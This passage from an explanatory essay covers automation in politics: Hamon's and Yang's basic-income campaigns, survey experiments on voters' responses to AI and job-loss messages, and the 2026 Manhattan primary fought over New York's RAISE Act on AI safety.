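Here $P$ is the monthly payment and $w$ is monthly take-home pay, both in euros. Someone with no earnings would get €600, and someone earning €1,000 would get €320. The payment reaches zero at about €2,140, close to the limit of 1.9 minimum wages. A conference of unions and employers would plan the extension to everyone later.

The Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017) put the cost of this version at €39 billion a year, about a ninth of its earlier estimate. It left the robot tax out of its sums because Hamon had not specified how to calculate it. Madec and Timbeau, in *Universal basic income*, estimated a net cost of €45 billion to €50 billion and thought the measure would make France one of the most equal countries in the European Union. They also warned that paying for it through income tax would raise marginal tax rates considerably, so people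 would keep less of each extra euro they earned.

The new version was easier to defend as social policy but much weaker as an answer to automation, since it mainly topped up the wages of people who still had jobs. France's basic-income campaigners complained that this first step was not a basic income. Voters who had liked the original idea now had less reason to vote for Hamon, and those who thought him a dreamer had already heard Valls call him one for two months.

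### The platform or the party?

Hamon finished fifth on 23 April with 6.36 per cent and 2,291,288 votes, according to Tendance Ouest's *Résultats de l'élection présidentielle 2017*. Hollande had won 28.6 per cent for the Socialists in the first round of 2012. Hamon's result is weak evidence that voters rejected the universal income, because the party had collapsed before he proposed it to them. AFP was already reporting in January that any Socialist nominee, Valls included, would finish fifth, and polls had given Hamon between 6 and 8 per cent before he won the nomination.

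In between, he had a brief recovery. A poll from the days after the primary shows what happened next.

| Candidate | Poll, late January (per cent) | Result, 23 April (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron, centre | 21 | 24.0 |
| Marine Le Pen, radical right | 25 | 21.3 |
| François Fillon, conservative | 22 | 20.0 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon, radical left | 10 | 19.6 |
| Benoît Hamon, Socialist | 15 | 6.4 |

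Hamon lost 8.6 points and Mélenchon gained 9.6, so their combined share hardly changed. Mélenchon also promised a higher minimum income and shorter hours, but not a universal payment. Much of the movement was probably tactical. Once Mélenchon was clearly ahead of Hamon, left-wing voters who wanted a candidate in the run-off had good reason to switch to him, whatever they thought about automation. But net changes don't show how individual voters moved. Some of Hamon's voters may have gone to Macron while some of Macron's or Le Pen's went to Mélenchon.

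Macron was already drawing Socialists in January, when Harris found that a quarter of the party's sympathisers who skipped the primary intended to vote for him. Several ministers later backed him, and Valls did so on 29 March, although the primary's candidates had promised to support the winner. Valls said his choice was about "being reasonable", in an Atlantic article reposted in Subjective Newsreader's *31 March 2017* (2017). By then, news coverage of Hamon's campaign focused on the defections, and even the Green candidate's withdrawal in his favour did not help.

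The platform may have cost him some votes among centrists who worried about taxes, and it may also have won him the extra points he had in February. But voters' desire to punish his party and the presence of a stronger candidate on each side of him explain most of the result.

Hamon lost his parliamentary seat that June and left the Socialists in July to found his own movement, Génération.s, which won 3.3 per cent in the 2019 European elections. In 2018 he called Macron a "specialist in counterfeits" for borrowing the language of basic income while keeping conditions on benefits. The European Parliament had already declined to endorse a robot tax when it adopted a report on robotics in February 2017, and no later French presidential candidate made one a central promise.

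### Yang's warning about truck drivers

Yang entered the presidential race in November 2017, more than two years before voting began. He had run a non-profit that placed graduates in start-ups in struggling cities, but said he had come to doubt that it could create jobs as fast as technology removed them. In his book *The War on Normal People*, published in April 2018, he argued that automation had already eliminated about 4 million factory jobs and helped to elect Donald Trump, and that it would now eliminate jobs among office clerks, shop assistants, restaurant staff and drivers. Together with factory workers, these groups make up nearly half the American workforce.

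Yang's favourite example was the truck driver. He said driving a truck was the most common job in 29 states. There were 3.5 million drivers, mostly men without degrees, and 7 million more people worked in the truck stops, motels and diners that served them. Driverless freight would save well over \$100 billion a year, so companies would have a strong incentive to replace the drivers quickly. He warned that this could lead to riots.

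Yang's lorry-driver example made an abstract forecast easy to picture, but its numbers were less solid than they sounded. The claim that driving was the most common job in 29 states came from a map by the broadcaster NPR, which got that result partly because the official categories grouped many kinds of driver together while splitting up other trades. The figure of 3.5 million drivers included people who drive delivery vans around town, and people who load and unload goods or deal with customers, tasks a self-driving lorry cannot do. The labour economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that automation threatened 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs, about a tenth of Yang's total. The timing was also off, since regular driverless freight runs on American highways began only in 2025, in Texas. By then language models were doing clerical work, which Yang had also listed as at risk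 but talked about much less.

### The Freedom Dividend

Yang proposed to pay every American citizen over 18 \$1,000 a month for life. He called the payment the Freedom Dividend, partly because the name tested well with voters. It had no means test and no work requirement, but people receiving food stamps or other cash-like benefits would have had to choose between those and the dividend. With about 235 million adult citizens, the gross cost would have been about \$2.8 trillion a year, well over half of total federal spending at the time.

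His campaign's own account of the funding was unusually detailed for a primary candidate.

| Source | Campaign's estimate (billion dollars a year) |
|---|---|
| Value-added tax of 10 per cent | 800 |
| Existing benefits that people would give up | 500 to 600 |
| Lower spending on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100 to 200 |
| Extra tax revenue from economic growth | 800 to 900 |
| **Total** | **2,200 to 2,500** |

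Taxes on high earners, financial trading and carbon emissions would cover the rest. Yang's alternative to a robot tax was the value-added tax, a sales tax that each company pays on the difference between its sales and its purchases. He argued that it would collect money from firms such as Amazon, which had paid no federal income tax for 2018. Yang wanted to share the proceeds of automation without discouraging it. Unlike Hamon's charge on value added, a value-added tax would not penalize automation, because companies can normally deduct the price of a new machine.

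The weakest entries in the table are the benefits and the growth. The \$500 billion to \$600 billion was roughly what the government spent on the programmes, and it could save all of that only if every recipient switched to the dividend. The growth figure came from a study by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, which estimated that such a payment would make the economy about \$2.5 trillion larger if the government borrowed the money. In the same model, most or all of the growth vanished if the government paid for the income with taxes on households, and Yang was proposing to use taxes. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes, calculated in 2019 that his plan would raise less than half of its cost. It estimated that a self-funding version would need a tax of 22 per cent and a dividend of \$750.

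If shops passed the whole 10 per cent tax on to customers, someone would have to spend \$120,000 a year on taxed goods before the tax cancelled out the \$12,000 dividend. Most people would gain. A single mother who gave up \$700 a month in benefits would gain only \$300, less the tax on what she bought, while a comfortable neighbour who received no benefits would get the full \$1,000. Critics on the left objected to this difference, and it probably explains why some of them saw the dividend as a way to shrink the welfare state.

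### Trade or automation

Yang had his best chance to make his argument on 15 October 2019, when twelve Democrats debated in Westerville, Ohio. A moderator asked what they would do about jobs lost to automation. Bernie Sanders proposed a federal job guarantee. Yang replied that most people did not want to work for the federal government, and that his dividend would reach them faster.

The moderator then reminded Elizabeth Warren, a senator from Massachusetts who was near the top of the polls, that she had called blaming automation "a good story, except it's not really true". Warren stood by it, saying the main cause of job losses was bad trade policy, written for giant companies with no loyalty to American workers. Yang answered that voters could see self-service kiosks in every supermarket and that his friends in California were testing driverless trucks. Warren then promised to raise Social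 Security, the public pension, by \$200 a month.

Warren had the stronger argument about past factory job losses, since Chinese imports had cut those jobs more sharply than robots had. Yang was talking mostly about the future, which past figures can't settle. Two days later, the economist Paul Krugman sided with Warren in The New York Times, citing growth in output per hour, the measure Johnson's commission had used in 1966. That growth had been about 1.5 per cent a year since 2007, less than half the rate the commission measured.

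The exchange between Warren and Yang is the clearest case since 1960 of presidential candidates differing in public about machines and jobs. But they disagreed about the cause of job losses, and voters who hoped for a remedy heard about trade rules, a job guarantee, bigger pensions and cash within a few minutes. Warren also blamed executives whom a president could punish, while Yang said repeatedly that nobody was to blame, that immigrants were not taking the jobs and that technology would improve whatever anyone did.

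Few of Yang's rivals copied his basic income proposal. Julián Castro, a former housing secretary, was open to trying a basic income, and Tulsi Gabbard, a congresswoman from Hawaii, praised the idea. Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, instead proposed a robot tax, as Hamon had, along with a new federal agency to supervise automation. Under his September 2019 plan, a large company that eliminated a job and did not replace it would pay five years of that worker's payroll taxes at once. De Blasio left the race two weeks later with support near zero, so his campaign is weak evidence of whether voters liked the tax.

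### Who supported Yang

Yang began with almost no name recognition. A long interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2019 changed that, and within a month Yang had the 65,000 donors he needed for the first debates. At the September debate he announced that his campaign would pay ten families \$1,000 a month for a year, and more than 400,000 people entered. He raised \$10 million in the third quarter of 2019 and \$16.5 million in the fourth. Among candidates who relied on donors, only Sanders, Pete Buttigieg, Joe Biden and Warren raised more that quarter.

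Yang's polling support grew more slowly. He had around 1 per cent nationally in the middle of 2019, about 3 per cent that autumn and between 4 and 5 per cent by the end of January. His low polling kept him out of the January debate. His supporters were disproportionately young, male and Asian American, and only loosely attached to the party. In an Emerson College poll that January, only about half of them said they would vote for whoever won the nomination, compared with nearly nine in ten of Biden's supporters, though the Yang group can't have been more than a few dozen people.

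Yang's supporters differed from the workers he talked about. Truck drivers are mostly middle-aged, and no known poll found that Yang did especially well with them or with other workers at high risk of automation. This may be partly because many white men without degrees no longer voted in Democratic primaries. His offer of \$1,000 a month also appealed for reasons unrelated to automation. A student, for example, might want the money to help with debts.

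In the Iowa caucuses on 3 February 2020, 8,914 people, or 5.1 per cent, backed Yang at the start. Supporters of any candidate with less than 15 per cent in a local meeting could then move to someone else, and only 1,758 were still with him at the end. The rest had joined another candidate or dropped out of the count. He received 1 per cent of the state's delegates. Eight days later he came eighth in New Hampshire, with 8,312 votes, and withdrew that night, saying he was a numbers man and could see that he would not win.

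Yang's effect on Americans' worry about automation is easier to judge than his effect on votes. The share of workers who told Gallup they feared technology would make their job obsolete stayed in the mid-teens from 2017 to 2021, a period that covers his whole campaign, and reached 22 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT arrived. Support for his remedy, a universal basic income, did rise. In HarrisX polls for The Hill, a political newspaper, the share of registered voters in favour went from 43 per cent in February 2019 to 49 per cent that September and 55 per cent in August 2020. The last increase came after the government had sent people payments during the pandemic, so Yang can claim credit for at most some of the first increase.

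### Cheques without robots

Five weeks after Yang withdrew, Republican senator Mitt Romney proposed sending \$1,000 to every American adult. Congress passed a version within days, and over the following year most adults received three payments worth up to \$3,200 in total, slightly more than three months of the Freedom Dividend. The Treasury showed that it could pay nearly everyone, which some had doubted when Yang proposed his plan. But politicians presented the money as temporary relief from a pandemic that had shut workplaces, so people could support it without having a view on automation.

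The nearest thing to a lasting payment was an expanded child tax credit, which gave most parents \$250 or \$300 a month per child from July to December 2021, when Congress let it lapse. Opinion on a basic income had already split by party. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center found 45 per cent in favour of giving all adult citizens \$1,000 a month and 54 per cent against. About two-thirds of Democrats supported the idea and almost four in five Republicans opposed it. Many cities set up small trials of guaranteed payments for poor residents, while Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws forbidding them.

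Yang scaled down his proposal, as Hamon had. When he ran for mayor of New York in 2021, he promised an average of \$2,000 a year to the city's 500,000 poorest residents, at a cost of \$1 billion. He led the early polls but finished fourth in the Democratic primary. That autumn he left the party to found the Forward Party, which campaigns mainly for changes to the voting system rather than for a basic income.

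The trials have answered part of Valls's objection that people would stop working. In the largest American trial, the research group OpenResearch, with money from OpenAI head Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes \$1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Observers may disagree about whether that reduction is serious, and the trial cannot show what people would do if the payment were permanent and went to everyone. Newer trials in the San Francisco Bay Area have paid about \$1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) discusses them as a possible response to work lost to AI, a reason that the organizers of most pandemic-era trials did not give.

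Yang has returned to the subject of automation. In July 2025 he repeated a law-firm partner's remark that AI was doing the work of junior associates. Herrera (2026), in *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, reports his view that AI is holding down wages and that new companies should therefore cut people's bills. His own company, a mobile-phone service called Noble Mobile, gives customers money back, but he found that investors would rather fund AI. According to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes \$15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026), in August 2026 he proposed \$15,000 for families and complained that political leaders had been slow to confront AI's effects on the economy.

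By late 2026, the most prominent people calling for payments of this kind were not running for office. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, lists Altman, who wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI creates, and Elon Musk, who wants a government-funded "Universal High Income" in case of mass unemployment. Musk had endorsed Yang in 2019. Both men run companies that build the systems they expect to put people out of work, a conflict that a rival candidate would surely point out.

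## Experiments on what voters do when politicians talk about machines and jobs

Hamon's and Yang's results are weak evidence of how voters respond to a warning about machines on its own, because both men tied the warning to an expensive cash payment and Hamon also represented a deeply unpopular party. Survey experiments can isolate the warning by randomly assigning which message each person reads, as experiments on offshoring have done, but they can't reproduce months of repeated warnings or a real election.

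Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported three such experiments in 2019. She gave people evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs than trade or immigration. If people oppose trade and immigration because they fear for their work, this evidence should have softened their opposition. It did so in none of the three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes Zhang as writing that it also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. The economists Golin and Rauh note in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023) that participants did revise their beliefs about automation.

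Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people support Donald Trump, and that they might instead feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers as groups. Her results are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that a worker who learns that robots threaten her job can still reasonably fear imports. An average can also hide a small group that does respond, as displaced workers did in Ladreit's experiment.

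### Knowing one's own risk and choosing a candidate

Voters might respond to news about their own jobs even if they ignore news about automation in general. In *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*, Heinrich and Witko (2022) told some Americans how likely technology was to replace them, then asked them to choose between hypothetical candidates with different priorities. They expected vulnerable workers to favour candidates who put the economy, unemployment or welfare programmes first. They ran the experiment with and without party labels on the candidates.

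Telling people their risk did not explain any differences in support for candidates with different priorities. When the candidates had party labels, workers in vulnerable jobs did respond to some priorities differently from other workers, whether or not they had been told their risk. Their preferences probably came from their circumstances or existing politics rather than from a conscious fear of machines.

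The information did make Republicans, and independents whose jobs were fairly safe, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates. Republicans shifted whether their own jobs were at high or low risk, so bad news about those jobs can't have caused the change. Perhaps thinking about threats to work pushed people back towards the party they already trusted. *Politics and perceptions of automation risk*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that Democrats gained little among more exposed voters, despite their reputation for supporting workers and the unemployed.

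Lenz's research on voters who adopt their party's positions would predict this. An American who knows a candidate's party already knows enough to choose, so the candidate's emphasis on jobs adds little. Issues should matter more in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, but Heinrich and Witko did not test voters' behaviour in an actual primary.

### Promising protection from machines

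Heinrich and Witko's candidates differed in their general priorities. Real candidates can make more specific promises, such as protecting workers from automation, and choose whom to blame. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) tested both in ten countries in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*

Each participant read one of nine excerpts from candidates' speeches. The candidate promised to protect workers against offshoring, against automation and AI, or against changes in consumer demand. A third of the excerpts contained only this promise. Another third added populist language, which sets ordinary people against a selfish elite, and the rest added both populism and an appeal to the national or ethnic majority. Since the researchers varied the threat and the language separately, they could see whether, for example, nationalist language worked better when the threat was offshoring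 than when it was machines.

Protection against technology was less popular than protection against either of the other threats. The comparison with consumer demand is more informative because neither automation nor a drop in demand necessarily gives a foreigner the laid-off worker's job. If automation were a weak campaign issue only because it offers no foreign rival to resent, as Baccini and colleagues suggest, protection against it should have been about as popular as protection against changing tastes. It was less popular, so something about technology itself seems to weaken the issue. Many people associate technology with progress or think nobody can stop it, and either belief would make a promise of protection less attractive.

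All versions of the message, including the plain promise, had some appeal to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A candidate who wants these workers' votes may therefore not need to blame immigrants or elites. That is encouraging for a campaign like Yang's, which said nobody was to blame, but the experiment also suggests that the wider electorate would be less interested. A candidate could gain support among anxious workers by talking about technology and still do better overall by talking about offshoring instead.

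### A speech in favour, a speech against and a speech in between

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked whether politicians' messages about machines and jobs would lead people to act. They had found that the leaders of the main parties in the United States, Germany and Italy rarely mentioned AI or automation on Facebook, and that there was little about either in the parties' manifestos. They wanted to know whether saying so little made electoral sense.

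They surveyed 11,418 adults in the three countries between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before Trump's second election victory. Only 24 per cent knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or copying the human brain. In the group that read no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce employment and 24 per cent expected an increase.

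The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

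Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose policies from a list. They could also choose to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or sign none. Of the 3,304 people who had read no speech, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic petition was chosen by 17 per cent, the balanced one by 16 per cent and the optimistic one by 12 per cent.

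The table shows how many percentage points each speech added to or took away from the answers of people who had read nothing.

| Response | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (indistinguishable from zero) |
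| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.9 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (indistinguishable from zero) | −3.4 | −0.9 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The speeches changed opinions roughly as expected. The warning raised the share of people who wanted intervention from about 64 per cent to about 71, but support for particular policies didn't rise to match. Support for redistribution, regulation and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after each of the three speeches, even the optimistic one. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

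The speeches generally weakened people's existing views. The optimist reduced calls for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimist raised concern about jobs mostly among those who had started out hopeful. Battiston and colleagues think this is one reason parties have avoided the subject. The speeches mostly moderated people who disagreed with the speaker, so they would be of little use to politicians looking for an issue that fires up their own side.

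Across the whole sample, 43 per cent of people chose a petition they said they would sign, but only 320 people, just under 3 per cent, signed it on the website. That is about one in fifteen of those who had said they were willing. The link appeared only at the end of the survey because the polling company would not let the researchers put it next to the question. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This rather generously assumes that every American would get the same personal invitation after spending a quarter of an hour thinking about machines.

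About two months after the first survey, 2,991 of the participants took a follow-up survey. By then, people who had read different speeches no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any particular policy. Two months of news about Trump's victory and the collapse of the German government had probably outweighed the effect of a three-paragraph speech. Half the participants in the follow-up said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, though mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

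### Does politicising AI put people off?

Battiston and colleagues found that people were less willing to sign after hearing that AI would be good for them or that its effects were uncertain, but not after hearing the warning. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, which would justify politicians' silence.

Reassurance understandably reduced signing, since people who have just heard that AI will create jobs have less reason to petition against it. The effect of the balanced speech is harder to explain. It reduced signing of the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, and most of those supporters seem to have signed nothing rather than switched to another petition. The fall in signing was concentrated among people who had expressed no clear opinion about AI and jobs before reading a speech. Hearing both sides may have persuaded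 them that they didn't know enough to sign anything.

Another possible reason is that the control group had less to do. People who read a speech also had to pass a quiz on it, and some gave up on the survey at that point. If the extra work made those who stayed about 3 points less willing to sign, whichever speech they had read, then the warning must have motivated people enough to make up the loss. The design can't rule this out, because nobody read a speech on an unrelated subject. Comparing the speeches directly avoids this problem. The share of people willing to sign was about 4 percentage points higher after the pessimistic speech than after either of the others, so a campaign that had already decided to talk about AI would do better to warn than to reassure.

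The fall in willingness to sign was also clearest in the United States, at about 5 points for both the optimistic and the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy it was between 1 and 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although the three countries did not differ reliably from one another. A 3-point fall would have little effect on actual signatures. If one in fifteen willing people goes on to sign, 2,700 readers would produce five or six fewer signatures. The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the speeches, so they could not check whether this happened.

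The pessimistic speech did make some people more willing to sign. Among those over 65, willingness rose by 6.7 points. Support for the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points, while support for the balanced one fell by about 1 point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Among people outside work, education and training, overall willingness to sign rose by 5.1 points, but this group was so large that it must include many pensioners. The researchers looked at about a dozen groups, so one positive result might be luck. But the increase in support for the pessimistic petition among the over-65s was four times its standard error, which is hard to put down to chance. People over 65 have little to fear for their own jobs, so they must mostly have been worried about other people's, perhaps their children's. Older people also vote at higher rates than the young.

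Battiston and colleagues also report that the speeches reduced polarisation. They measure it with

$$I = 4\,O\,P$$

where $O$ is the share of people on the optimistic side and $P$ the share on the pessimistic side. The index is 1 when the two camps have half the people each and 0 when one of them is empty. Before the speeches it stood at 0.33. Of the signatures on the website, 12 per cent went to the optimistic petition and 36 per cent to the pessimistic one, which gives 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or about 0.17.

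The fall is real, but it happened partly because hardly anyone signed the optimistic petition. If everybody had signed the pessimistic one, the index would have been zero. The remaining 52 per cent signed the balanced petition, which also asks politicians to protect workers. So 88 per cent of signers asked for some protection, and they differed over whether the government should also promote AI. That gives the parties a reason to adopt nearly the same position, in which case the issue would decide few votes.

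The more basic difficulty is that the invented politicians had no party labels and each participant read only one speech, so nobody saw two politicians disagree. The issue was therefore never politicised within the experiment. Real party labels could have made the speeches more or less powerful, and voters' expectations about AI already differ along party lines. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans who expected AI mainly to replace workers were more likely to have voted Republican, while those who expected it to make workers more productive were more likely to have voted Democratic. The experiment also came before the 2026 campaigns, in which candidates took sides on AI and spent heavily to publicise their positions. It is good evidence about the effect of a single speech by an unknown politician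 in 2024, but much weaker evidence about a debate that lasts for months.

### When somebody answers back

In a real campaign, an opponent can reply to a warning about machines. Two further experiments show what might work.

In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States that a company was bringing in a new labour-saving technology. Some read a news article about lost jobs and wages, with no mention of benefits. Others read that the change would eliminate some jobs, create others and possibly lower prices. The rest saw four tables of figures for jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers varied at random to separate the effect of each.

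People who read about benefits as well as costs thought the company's decision fairer than those who read only about the costs. A vague description of the benefits improved their opinion more than figures did, perhaps because readers imagined larger benefits. In the tables, price mattered by far the most. Price cuts of 20 to 50 per cent made people much more likely to call the decision fair, whether the product was a car, a plane, a smartphone or a vaccine. A politician defending automation should therefore talk about cheaper goods and perhaps avoid numbers. The information changed people's judgement of the company but not what they wanted the government to do, and retraining was the most popular policy in every group.

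The other reply is that machines don't reduce employment overall. In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (*The End of Work Feels Near*, 2022) studied 5,147 American and German workers and job-seekers and told some of them this, citing research on industrial robots in many countries. The information slightly reduced their concern about rising unemployment, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Its effect on policy preferences depended on their earlier views of technology. Optimists wanted less government intervention, neutral participants wanted slightly more, and pessimists worried less about unemployment but still wanted the same policies.

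The change in people's worries was still there when the researchers surveyed them again, unlike the effects of Battiston's speeches. A fact may stay with people longer than a politician's prediction because they can recall it when the subject comes up. But this fact was about factory robots before 2019, so a candidate who used it now to reassure office workers about AI would be going beyond the evidence.

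### Seeing a machine do one's own work

Battiston's speeches were all about the economy as a whole, and none made participants more afraid for their own jobs. If anything, participants became slightly more hopeful about their own prospects. Experiments focused on a person's own occupation have had larger and stranger effects.

Golin and Rauh asked about 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. They then told some of them the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey. This would have been bad news for a clerk who had guessed 10 per cent and learned that other clerks said 40, and good news for one who had guessed 70. The researchers attributed the figures to Oxford economists for some participants and to people in similar jobs for the rest, though all of them came from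 the survey. Workers were somewhat more influenced by figures attributed to their peers, but the difference was small.

Workers who learned that the risk was 50 to 100 points higher than they had thought wanted more redistribution. They raised their preferred average income tax rate by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the universal basic income they wanted. They also said they were more likely to join a union, and placed themselves further to the left, but they did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation. The tax effect is large for a single number shown on a screen, but much smaller than a simple comparison of workers would suggest. Among participants who had received no information, those certain of losing their jobs wanted a tax rate of about a third, compared with less than 15 per cent for those who felt safe. Most of the discrepancy between this comparison and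 the experimental effect probably arises because the two groups differed in other ways, or because people only partly believed the new figure.

However, workers who received bad news also became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, and those who received good news became more likely to. This matches the lower turnout that Chugunova and colleagues found in places with many robots, and supports their view that robots caused it. It is also a problem for candidates, because the people whom bad news made most supportive of a larger welfare state were also less inclined to vote for one. In Battiston's experiment, the warning did not make people less willing to act. One difference is that the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, whereas Golin and Rauh told people about a risk without offering a remedy. If that explains the different results, a warning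 discourages voters only when nobody offers to do anything about the risk. But the comparison is loose, because signing a petition is different from voting.

A 2025 experiment used videos instead of probabilities. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, whose earlier work linked robots to radical-right voting, worked with the political scientist Aina Gallego to show workers a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary of the unpublished results, the videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

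This is almost the reverse of what Golin and Rauh found, perhaps because people pictured different things. A high probability of losing one's job suggests a future without wages, which makes higher benefits an obvious answer, while a video of a particular machine doing particular work makes restricting the machine the obvious one. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found something similar in Spain with an experiment that prompted people to think about technology at work. Most Spanish workers thought new technology was good for them, but the worried minority wanted the government to slow it down and showed little sign of wanting more compensation.

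People may also want to keep their work for reasons other than pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered 120 per cent of their salary to leave. Among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status, those who expected AI to harm their industry were especially pessimistic about politics and likely to see the system as rigged. The link was weaker among people who worked mainly for the money. For voters like the first group, Yang's \$1,000 a month would be a poor replacement for a job. But most people in the survey would have taken the money and left, so attachment to work can explain only part of the preference for restrictions. Jacobs also measured everything at one time,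 so the link may exist because pessimists expect the worst of both AI and politics.

Using AI has a different effect from watching it work. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) gave some participants help from generative AI and then asked for their views. These participants felt no more at risk than the others, liked AI better and were less inclined to limit its use, yet they also moved to the left and supported progressive social policy more. People who have just had AI's help with a task probably see it as an assistant, while people who watch it do the task alone are more likely to see a replacement. The leftward shift suggests that even satisfied users worried about what AI would do to other people.

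A candidate who wanted to make AI an issue would therefore have good reason to show voters a machine doing their own jobs, but that is hard to do in a speech. A television audience includes nurses, drivers and accountants, and each would need a different film. Online advertising can reach people by occupation, so a campaign could show each group something closer to the videos that Anelli and his colleagues used. Such a campaign would probably increase support for regulating AI more than support for a basic income, and it would still have to persuade frightened workers that voting could help.

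## The 2026 Manhattan primary fought over AI regulation

Unlike the survey experiments, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026 had real candidates, months of advertising and rivals who answered back. The district covers midtown Manhattan and the neighbourhoods on either side of Central Park. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, so the primary in effect chose the successor to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Micah Lasher, a former Nadler aide, won with about 39 per cent of the vote, and Alex Bores came second with about 35. AI companies' investors, executives and allies spent about \$27 million campaigning for and against Bores.

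Like Lasher, Bores was a member of the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature. According to Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, Bores comes from a union family and has a degree in industrial and labour relations and a master's in computer science. He also worked for Palantir, a data company, and says he left because of its work for the immigration authorities. He became nationally known because of a state law on AI safety.

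### The RAISE Act

Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025. It originally applied to companies that had spent more than \$100 million on computing power to train advanced models, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called a complete rewrite, largely in line with a weaker Californian law. Legislators won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027.

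The final text, published by the New York State Senate, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk tests and say how much outsiders were involved. Every three months they must send a state office a summary of any risks they have found in using their models internally. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones.

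The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This threshold is much lower than mass death or a lasting loss of human control, but job loss does not count at any scale. A developer would not have to report that its model had put a million people out of work if the model was functioning as intended.

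### Who paid for the fight

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than \$100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity also contributed. According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

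On 17 November the leaders of Leading the Future named Bores as their first target. They said his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" America's advantage in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley Is Spending \$10 Million Against My Campaign* that they later pledged at least \$10 million to defeat him. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the super PAC opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version. It then kept spending against him. The continued spending makes most sense as a warning to other legislators, and Bores says the founders openly wanted to "make an example" of him.

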